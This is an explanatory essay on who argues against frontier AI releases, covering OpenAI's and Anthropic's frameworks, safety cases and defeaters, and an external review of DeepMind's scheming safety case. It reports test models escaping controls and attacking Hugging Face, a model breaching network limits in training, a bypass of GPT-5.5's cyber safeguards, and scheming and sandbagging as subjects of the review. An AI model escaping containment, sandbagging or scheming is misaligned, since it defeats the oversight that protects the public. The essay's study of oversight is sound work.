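# Who argues against the release of a frontier AI model: opposing representation in release and safety decisions

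## How a frontier model release is decided

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Only a handful of organisations, mostly private companies, build them. The company that builds a model also tests it for dangers, writes the argument that the remaining danger is acceptable, and decides whether to train the model further, let its own staff use it, or offer it to customers. If the argument is wrong, much of the harm falls on people who never saw it, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker has disabled with a model's help. These people take no part in the decision, so it matters whether anyone has the job of arguing their side.

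A capability threshold is a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which a developer treats a model as able to contribute to severe harm. A safeguard is any measure that makes such harm less likely, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring how customers use it. A system card is the document a developer publishes at a model's launch to describe the model and its safety tests. A risk report is a developer's published account of the risks its models pose and why it judges those risks acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

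The safety case is the most demanding of these documents, and AI companies have borrowed it from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. In the paper's sketch of a case for a chatbot, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million, and the argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to whoever decides. Everyone is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues admit that little empirical evidence shows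 safety cases work, and that critics accuse them of giving false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

### The chain of decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for these decisions. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research, with two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during its development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole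 attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

Suppose a new model may have reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a warning score set beforehand. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Slower checks can follow, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. The automated results go into a Capabilities Report.

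That report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations in the information. The group then recommends release, asks for further tests of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions. Under the framework, it should try to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

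The recommendation is not binding. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who makes any final decision required of the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision if it finds that necessary.

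The group best placed to object is made up of people appointed by the person they would be objecting to. They may still object, and the framework has some safeguards. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, so leadership would find it hard to overrule the group without colleagues noticing. But only the board can stop leadership, and the framework does not require the board's committee to review each release beforehand.

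OpenAI decides whether to involve outsiders. The advisory group "may opt" to obtain independent expert opinions, and OpenAI will work with outside testers when it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for compliance with Californian and European law, also requires the company to write down why it accepts a risk and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would cease to hold. A sceptic would want to read that list first, but the proponent of the release writes it.

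### What changed in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models and developed ways to reduce them. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the work went to existing teams, with separate teams taking on cybersecurity and biological risks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as a way to tie research, safety and model development more closely together. The timing drew attention because OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had escaped their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company's head of systems safety had also left.

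The formal decision process stayed the same. The 2025 framework gives formal roles to the advisory group, leadership and the board, but none to the Preparedness team by name, so OpenAI could dissolve the team without amending the text. The dissolution instead affects the people who produce the evidence. Brockman's argument has some merit, since safety staff who work beside the builders may spot problems earlier and get them fixed faster. But a separate team can disagree as a team and present biological and cyber concerns to the advisory group together. Specialists spread across several departments will probably find that harder, and some may report to managers who want the model finished.

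OpenAI is also rewriting the framework itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, fitted the systems it was building. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI said structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and it described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

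The November post is less strict than the 2025 rules about who conducts that review. In 2025, OpenAI made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing every deployment in scope, but it now writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The change may mean nothing, since a blog post is not a formal policy. But if the rewritten framework keeps this wording, the one internal review that every covered release had to pass becomes optional. Meanwhile, OpenAI has agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, from four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

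### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses its own Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is based on risk reports and documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, according to Anthropic's page about it. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

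Under the old pledge, an opponent only had to show, at least in principle, that the safeguards fell short. Now someone who wants Anthropic to stop may also have to argue about the state of the AI race, which the company knows far more about than any outsider. OpenAI has a similar but milder provision. It may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. At both companies, an argument about competitors can affect a safety decision, and the company assesses that argument itself.

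### Five decisions open to challenge

Much of the danger from a frontier model can arise before its public release, which gets most of the press coverage. Someone arguing for the people at risk could contest five decisions.

The earliest decision is whether to start or resume a training run. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after 20 September 2026, when a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt lasted 11 days. Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Someone chose the length of each delay, and an opponent would want to see OpenAI's repair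 work and argue about whether 11 days was enough.

The next stage is internal use, including testing. The models that attacked Hugging Face were at this stage, and no customers were using them. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, and this monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing. A company has an obvious reason not to spend that computing on a model it believes is harmless, and a critic with standing at this stage could have challenged that belief.

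Release itself can move quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI's leadership had decided that the new protections were sufficient.

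Whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be are separate questions, and people can object to the safeguards as too strict or too weak. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber functions and warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that could slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A small firm defending its own network might well want the restrictions loosened, while the possible victims of an attack would want them tightened. Because the public's interests differ here, anyone who claims to speak for the public will have to say which part of it they represent.

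The last stage is withdrawal. OpenAI commits to reviewing whether its safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. The framework has no separate procedure for withdrawing a model, or for an outsider to request a withdrawal.

### GPT-5.5, April 2026

The release of GPT-5.5 shows how these steps fit together and where there is a gap between them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, judged it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had a model of similar ability, Mythos, and kept it from general release. OpenAI chose to offer a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and rely on safeguards that would make the model refuse worrying cyber requests, except from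 users OpenAI had vetted.

The institute also tested those safeguards and, after six hours of expert effort, found a general way around them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had brought in confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified serious case. But the institute was unable to run the tests needed to verify that configuration. Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Hashim objects that companies make the final decision alone, and adds that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same. He does not claim that the model was dangerous. The fix may have worked, and OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts.

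Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for further evaluation of safeguards before it recommends a release, and a second round of tests by the institute would have qualified. But the group was not required to ask, and the framework gave the institute no right to insist. If an evaluator finds a fault and cannot check the repair, its finding is out of date by launch day, and the developer can truthfully reply that it has since changed the system.

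OpenAI's framework assigned no one to argue against the release. The institute's experts attacked the safeguards, but their job was to test the system, not to argue that OpenAI should hold it back. OpenAI's own testers measure and report. The advisory group weighs the reports and may recommend against release, but none of its members is assigned to make the case for doing so. Leadership decides, and the board's committee oversees. Employees can raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company carries it out. Someone may well have argued hard for delay, since written procedures are poor evidence of what people say in meetings, but that person would have done so on their own initiative, and nothing in the framework required leadership to reply. The argument that reached the public came after the release, from Hashim, a journalist without access to the system.

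## What adversarial review is, and how a counter-case is built

In adversarial review, someone is assigned to make the strongest honest case against a proposed decision, and the decision-maker must answer it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, nobody had this assignment.

The definition has three conditions. First, a person or team must be assigned to oppose release, so that the objection does not depend on an employee's courage or a journalist's curiosity. This opponent takes a side but may not misstate the evidence. Second, the opponent's argument must reach a conclusion about the decision, such as "do not release this model with these safeguards" or "not yet", whereas a test produces a score. Third, a decider who goes ahead despite the objection must give reasons. This is much weaker than a veto, since a chief executive meets the condition if she reads the case against release, explains why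 she finds it unconvincing and releases the model.

Several familiar practices meet some of these conditions.

| Practice | Assigned opponent | Argument aimed at the decision | Decider must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes, against the system | No | No |
| Capability evaluation | No | No | No |
| Audit against a standard | No | Only indirectly | Not usually |
| Confirmatory assessment | No | Partly | No |
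| Peer review | No | Yes, but about publication | Yes |
| Public consultation | No | Yes | In some legal systems |

Red-teamers attack the model rather than the case for releasing it, so red-teaming is not adversarial review, though it is the practice most easily mistaken for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls red-teaming adversarial testing. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that testers look for ways to break safety measures, while other assessors check that the measures exist. A red-teamer who gets around a model's refusals has found a flaw, but someone else decides whether the flaw should delay the launch. The UK's AI Security Institute was in that position with GPT-5.5. Capability evaluation is even less like adversarial review, because it measures what a model can do, and the same result may help either side.

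*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get deep access to non-public information, verify companies' safety and security claims, and compare their practices with regulations, industry best practice and the companies' own policies. The audit would also cover safety decision-making. These auditors would see much more than most critics do, but an auditor has to be impartial, and a company can comply fully with a standard that is too weak. The proposal also gives the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, without giving the people exposed to the risk a matching right to have the company answer them.

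Confirmatory assessment comes closest to adversarial review. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term for outside checks on a developer's own assessment, which can mean rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or reviewing its whole chain of reasoning, including a safety case. A reviewer of the reasoning looks for faults such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and good criticism of this kind could stop a release. But the reviewer's task is to find out whether the developer's conclusion is well supported, and the reviewer may properly conclude that it is. If the reviewer concludes that it isn't, the Forum's proposals don't require the developer to reply.

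In peer review, authors normally have to answer the referees before an editor accepts their paper, which is a stronger duty than any AI company has accepted towards its critics. But referees judge whether the work deserves publication, and a sound paper about a dangerous model may well deserve it. Referees are also free to support the paper. In a public consultation, anyone can argue against the decision itself, and some legal systems require the authority to respond to significant comments. However, nobody is assigned to comment, and the people most exposed to harm may never hear that the consultation is open.

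A company could turn red-teaming into adversarial review without hiring anyone new. It would ask the red-teamers to write down what their findings imply for the release, and require whoever approves the release to reply in writing. To write a good case, the red-teamers would need to know how to find flaws in arguments, in addition to flaws in models.

### How to attack a safety case

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so critics need a way to say exactly where it fails. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as what a model can do or how its users behave. Evidence is data, and an argument is the inference from evidence to a claim, or from smaller claims to a larger one. If an inference relies on an unstated assumption, the writer adds the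 assumption as a side-claim so that critics can see it.

In an invented example, a company wants to release a model. Its top-level claim is that releasing the model will not help an unskilled attacker shut down a hospital's computers. The company supports the claim as follows.

- **Refusal.** The model refuses to help with such attacks. Evidence: it refused 998 of 1,000 test requests.
- **Monitoring.** The company cuts off anyone who gets past the refusals within an hour. Evidence: in 20 drills, staff posed as attackers, and the company banned every account in time.
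- **Side-claim.** An unskilled attacker would need the model's help for much longer than an hour.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it stands, invalidates a step in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. One, the rebutting defeater, offers evidence that a claim is false. Suppose a security firm reports that a trainee with no experience, helped by the model, brought down a practice hospital network in 40 minutes. That report, if correct, would show that the side-claim is false.

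An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. Suppose the company took its 1,000 test requests from the same collection it had used to train the model to refuse. The score of 998 is accurate, but it may show only that the model learned to refuse requests from that collection.

An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is correct. The company did ban all 20 accounts within the hour, but a banned attacker can open another account, so banning an account does not necessarily cut off the attacker.

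The repair depends on the type of defeater. The company can answer the undermining defeater with fresh test requests. It can answer the undercutting one by checking customers' identities, which changes the system as well as the argument. If the rebutting defeater survives scrutiny, the company has to strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back, because new documentation will not help. Some doubts are small enough to leave unresolved, provided the company records them and the decider accepts the risk.

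Critics can also look at what a case leaves out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists untreated hazards among the sources of doubt. The invented case covers only unskilled attackers, but a criminal gang with years of experience might gain far more from the model. Shutting down a hospital harms patients regardless of the attacker's skill, so someone arguing for them would probably start with this omission.

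### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A little probability theory shows what an undermining defeater does. Barrett and colleagues describe several measures of how far evidence supports a claim. One of them, the Eells measure, subtracts the probability of the claim before the evidence from its probability afterwards:

Eells(C, E) = P(C | E) − P(C)

Suppose the decider starts with a 50 per cent probability that the refusal claim is true. Suppose also that a model that reliably refuses has a 90 per cent chance of scoring at least 998 on the test, and that an unreliable model trained on the same requests has an 80 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, such a score should raise the decider's probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent. If the test had used new requests, an unreliable model might have had only a 10 per cent chance of scoring that high, and the same result would have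 raised the probability to 90 per cent.

Small doubts about each part of a safety case also add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse that had just seven components, all necessary. To have 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the whole falls to about 70 per cent. This helps an opponent, who can concentrate on the weakest component while the developer has to defend all of them.

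The arithmetic assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs every one of them. A developer can strengthen a claim with several separate lines of argument, so that the others still hold if one fails. The percentages are more useful for comparing weak points than for deciding that a model is 95 per cent safe. Barrett and colleagues report a survey of 19 practitioners in which 13 had a negative view of such calculations and only one had a positive view.

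### From separate doubts to a counter-case

A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own evidence, that a safety case does not justify the decision. A list of defeaters is easier to dismiss as minor unfinished work. The idea comes from Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Its users first build the positive case for safety, then search systematically for defeaters and try to resolve them, and finally judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They aim to test the case until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing a counter-case against the top claim as one way to search for defeaters, partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes.

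In the hospital example, the negation is that releasing the model *would* help an unskilled attacker shut down a hospital's computers. The opponent might support it with three claims. Attackers can get past the refusals, because an outside team succeeded with 300 of 1,000 new requests. They can finish before the company bans them, because the trainee took 40 minutes. The target is realistic, because the practice network copied one that a real hospital uses. The company might respond by showing that the trainee had a tutor, or that the hospital has since replaced the network. The two sides would then be arguing about facts that bear on the release, and the decider could follow the dispute without being an engineer.

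The opponent can also make a more modest counter-case, arguing only that the company has not shown the model to be safe. This takes far less work, since the opponent can use the company's own documents and run no experiments. Buhl and colleagues propose that a system should count as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, and if everyone follows that rule, the modest case should be enough. In practice, a decision-maker under commercial pressure may reply that nobody has demonstrated any harm, so an opponent with enough resources has good reason to attempt the stronger version.

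Good developers look for defeaters themselves, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people who write a safety case for their own product are reasoning towards a conclusion they want. Even honest developers might choose test tasks on which a dangerous ability is less likely to show. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the work as in a criminal trial, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be neutral. The developer argues for safety as strongly as possible and opponents look for flaws, so that the two sides' biases cancel out or at least correct each other substantially. The researchers recommend that some of these opponents, whom they call "safety-case red-teamers", come from outside the company.

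I expect the cancelling to work only when the two sides have comparable resources. A volunteer with a copy of the published report will not match a developer with full access to the model and a large safety staff. The developer also tends to control what happens to a doubt after someone raises it. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence, their effect on the logic, the chance that they are right, and the effort needed to resolve them. A busy safety team needs some ranking of this kind, but the people exposed to the harm are unlikely to accept the developer's effort as a reason to put off resolving a serious doubt.

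Writing defeaters is also a young practice. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) say that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently, have no standard for documenting them and find them hard to review. They propose a standard card for each defeater and tried the format in two case studies from different fields. A standard format matters to an opponent because a developer can easily dismiss a doubt if it is unclear which step of the argument it would break.

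### The review of DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The fullest public attempt to do this to a real frontier model concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. It then argued from test results that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If severe harm requires both, lacking either is enough to prevent it, so an opponent has to attack the premises.

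*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that used Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Each reviewer read the safety case alone before the group discussed it, so that they would not all settle on the same objections. They then examined the case's scope, modelled the system, traced possible routes to harm, checked the logic and weighed the evidence.

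Many of the problems were in the wording. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had written that the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the argument covered only harm through scheming. The reviewers also listed eleven components that a deployed system would contain, including tools, memory, monitors and human reviewers. By their account, DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself.

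Their check of the logic produced a list of 20 defeaters, and they marked ten of these as doubts DeepMind had already raised. This is to DeepMind's credit, and it suggests that developers can see some of the faults in their own work. But DeepMind had neither estimated the risk from these ten doubts nor explained why it was acceptable, and the outsiders contributed by insisting that the doubts still needed an answer.

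#### The counter-examples

DeepMind based its premise about stealth on the claim that employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by an estimate the reviewers cite, cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases a harmful change passed through the ordinary controls without anyone needing special skill at concealment.

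CrowdStrike is a strong rebutting defeater to the claim about employees as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, because its loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents and that its case was about deliberate, hidden action. That would be fair, but it would then have to narrow its headline claim to match, which is one of the changes the reviewers asked for.

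#### The three counter-cases

The reviewers wrote three modest counter-cases, in which they argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They did not try to prove that Gemini would cause harm.

One concerned DeepMind's reliance on tests and combined six arguments, any of which would be enough on its own if it were strong enough. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness measured essentially the same thing, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim, and two others counted weakly against it. The tests recorded what the model did, which doesn't establish what it could have done. DeepMind gave no argument that tests of behaviour alone could support such a serious claim. Safety engineers typically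 want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm, and no known method can establish that by testing a system only from the outside.

Another attacked DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified who would check the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut the model down. The reviewers doubted that oversight designed for employees would work for software that acts faster than people and produces more than they can read. They also pointed out that constant alerts tire people, that people trust automated systems too much, and that there is a commercial incentive to check less.

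The remaining counter-case was that testing the product is not enough to justify deployment. The company also has to show that later versions will match the one it tested, that its testing equipment is reliable, that managers will resist pressure to weaken controls, and that its safety staff are competent. Aviation and nuclear regulators would consider this normal. DeepMind would find this counter-case the hardest to answer with more tests, because it concerns the company rather than the product.

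#### The verdict on the evidence

The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They decided to publish five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of numbers, because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The results gave moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. The grades for situational awareness were the same. The two reviewers who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

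The reviewers found important gaps, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and its tests. Other developers could easily draw the wrong conclusion, that they should avoid such criticism by not publishing a safety case.

#### How far the review counts as opposition

The reviewers set out to argue the opposing side, but they had appointed themselves. There was only one round of review. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. With more dialogue, the reviewers could have stopped early, asked DeepMind for the missing documents, and perhaps learned that some of the gaps existed only in the published version. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has worked more closely with Anthropic in reviewing its risk reports.

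The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind intended it as research. But if it was only research, that leaves open what argument DeepMind did rely on.

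The review appeared on 27 April 2026, almost a year after the safety case and too late to affect the original decision. Even three months is longer than the few weeks between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. Six people working full time could in principle do four person-months of work in about three weeks, but only if they had the documents on the first day, and the developer would then need time to respond.

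Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0, and Barrett had already led the 2025 paper recommending it for frontier AI, so their conclusion that the method works well deserves some caution. The individual objections do not depend on that conclusion, and readers can check them against DeepMind's paper.

### Paper safety

Some safety engineers would say that all this effort improves the wrong thing. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the British government's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the loss an accident waiting to happen. Design choices and modifications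 from the 1960s onwards had created a risk of fuel touching pipes at 400 degrees.

A good safety case should have caught this. The Nimrod's was a paperwork exercise, which Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* calls "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Consultants charged more than £3 million for one stage of it. Worse, it gave people a false sense of security and took resources away from managing the danger. The aircraft's long record of successful flights also seems to have made the people writing the safety case less curious. The inquiry called this "paper safety". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the same condition as a paperwork culture, in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

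Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, defend safety cases, but only as engineers in older industries use them, from the start of a design until the product goes out of service. In their account, an aircraft engine is safe because its makers took specific decisions throughout development to reduce the danger, and the final tests are one step among many. Much of the work on AI safety cases instead starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe because the developer has found nothing wrong with it. Feakins et al. fear that this invites confirmation bias, since by then the company has spent money on the model and wants to launch it.

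A mandated opponent is the obvious remedy for the bias. Someone whose job is to show that the aircraft is unsafe has a reason to look at the pipes. The opponent's task has to be explicit, because independence removes one reason to approve a weak case without giving anyone a reason to attack it. QinetiQ was an independent adviser on the Nimrod, and its presence did not save the aircraft. We can't know whether an assigned opponent would have found the fault. A lazy or badly informed one would only have added more paperwork, and people who argue against a decision only because they were told to, as devil's advocates do, may not be very persuasive.

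Another difficulty is that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected "risk cases", according to Feakins and colleagues, who criticise AI researchers for reviving the idea of reviewing one alongside a safety case. The rejection may be weaker evidence against counter-cases than it seems, because the risk case was to be a shorter document by the same organisation, not an opposing document by someone else. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says the risk case that came out of the Nimrod inquiry was to be succinct and "home-grown", and Feakins and colleagues say that such documents were originally meant to replace safety cases.

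Their point about timing is harder to answer. An opponent who first sees the argument in the week of the launch can ask for a delay or tighter safeguards, but the choices about training data, architecture and monitoring were made months earlier. An opponent would need to take part in the review before internal use that OpenAI now describes to challenge those choices while it is still practical for the company to change them.

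## Why affected people go unheard, and what adequate representation requires

Affected parties are people who would bear the harms or lose the benefits of a decision but take no part in making it. Anyone who proposes to give them a representative assumes they will not find one themselves. The argument for that assumption has four premises.

1. Release decisions put risk on people who take no part in them.
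2. Each of these people has too small or too uncertain a stake to justify the cost of contesting a decision.
3. The developer holds most of the evidence.
4. No procedure obliges anyone to hear the people at risk.

If the premises hold, the case against a release will usually be weaker than the facts would support, because nobody has done the work of making it. Most releases may still be right, but a decision-maker who hears only one side argued well will struggle to identify the ones that aren't.

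### The argument from diffuse interests

A hospital's patients have no part in releasing a model that an attacker uses against the hospital. Pressure on developers from customers and investors, which a defender of the present system would cite, does not reliably protect these patients. It works well when the buyer suffers the harm, since a hospital will not buy a model that leaks its records. In a cyberattack, however, the buyer may be the attacker, who has no complaint about the product, and the hospital may never have bought anything. Investors lose money if a disaster ruins the company, but they care about the victims' losses only so far as these become the company's losses, and they also profit from an early launch. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that other industries don't rely on this pressure. Food and drug makers have customers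 and investors too, and governments still do not let them be the only judges of their products' safety.

The premise about small stakes comes from economics. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because whoever acts bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Self-interested people will leave the work to others unless the group is small or something compels or rewards them individually. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalls that this claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The book's last chapter ends with the "forgotten groups" who "suffer in silence".

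Suppose a release gives each of 50 million people a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 million. Each person's expected loss (the chance multiplied by the amount) is £1, and the group's is £50 million. A serious challenge to the release would cost £500,000, or a penny each, so the group should be willing to pay for it. But nobody will spend £500,000 to avoid an expected loss of £1, and each person can reason that the challenge will succeed or fail without their penny. If a delay would also cost the developer £50 million, the developer will readily spend £500,000 on arguing for release, and the decider will hear only the developer's side.

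Olson's critics reasonably reply that a large group is more likely than a small one to contain a few people with the money and commitment to start a movement. In a paper on the paradox of group size, the sociologist Pamela Oliver observes that Black Americans and women have produced much larger movements than Armenian-Americans or paraplegics. Critics of AI releases fit her account, since academics and journalists do object voluntarily. However, her examples are groups whose members know that they belong, which is not true of the future victims of a cyberattack. Her argument suggests that large groups are less likely to go unheard, but if a few committed people speak for millions, those few choose what to say, and they may not want what the group wants.

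When each person's stake is too small to justify a lawsuit, courts can also allow a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. The US Supreme Court explained in *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), quoting a lower court, that this combines small potential payments into something worth a lawyer's labour. A developer that expects such a suit has a reason to be careful before releasing a model, so perhaps nobody needs to oppose the release.

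But *Amchem* was about asbestos, where waiting until after the harm worked badly. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part, wrote that workplace asbestos had reached between 13 and 21 million workers and led to several hundred thousand lawsuits. Some of the most seriously injured had received little or no compensation. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, and OpenAI's framework addresses harms of hundreds of billions of dollars. Liability still helps opponents of a release, because a developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to listen to objections beforehand.

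People outside an AI company have far less evidence about its models than the company does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. A company's safety staff can see the evidence, and many of them presumably took the job because they worry about the public. They are probably the best protection the public now has. But their employer sets their tasks and pay and can dissolve their team, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness team in August 2026. They may also have written the safety case they would need to argue against. The California report recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, which suggests that employees cannot always take their objections outside the company.

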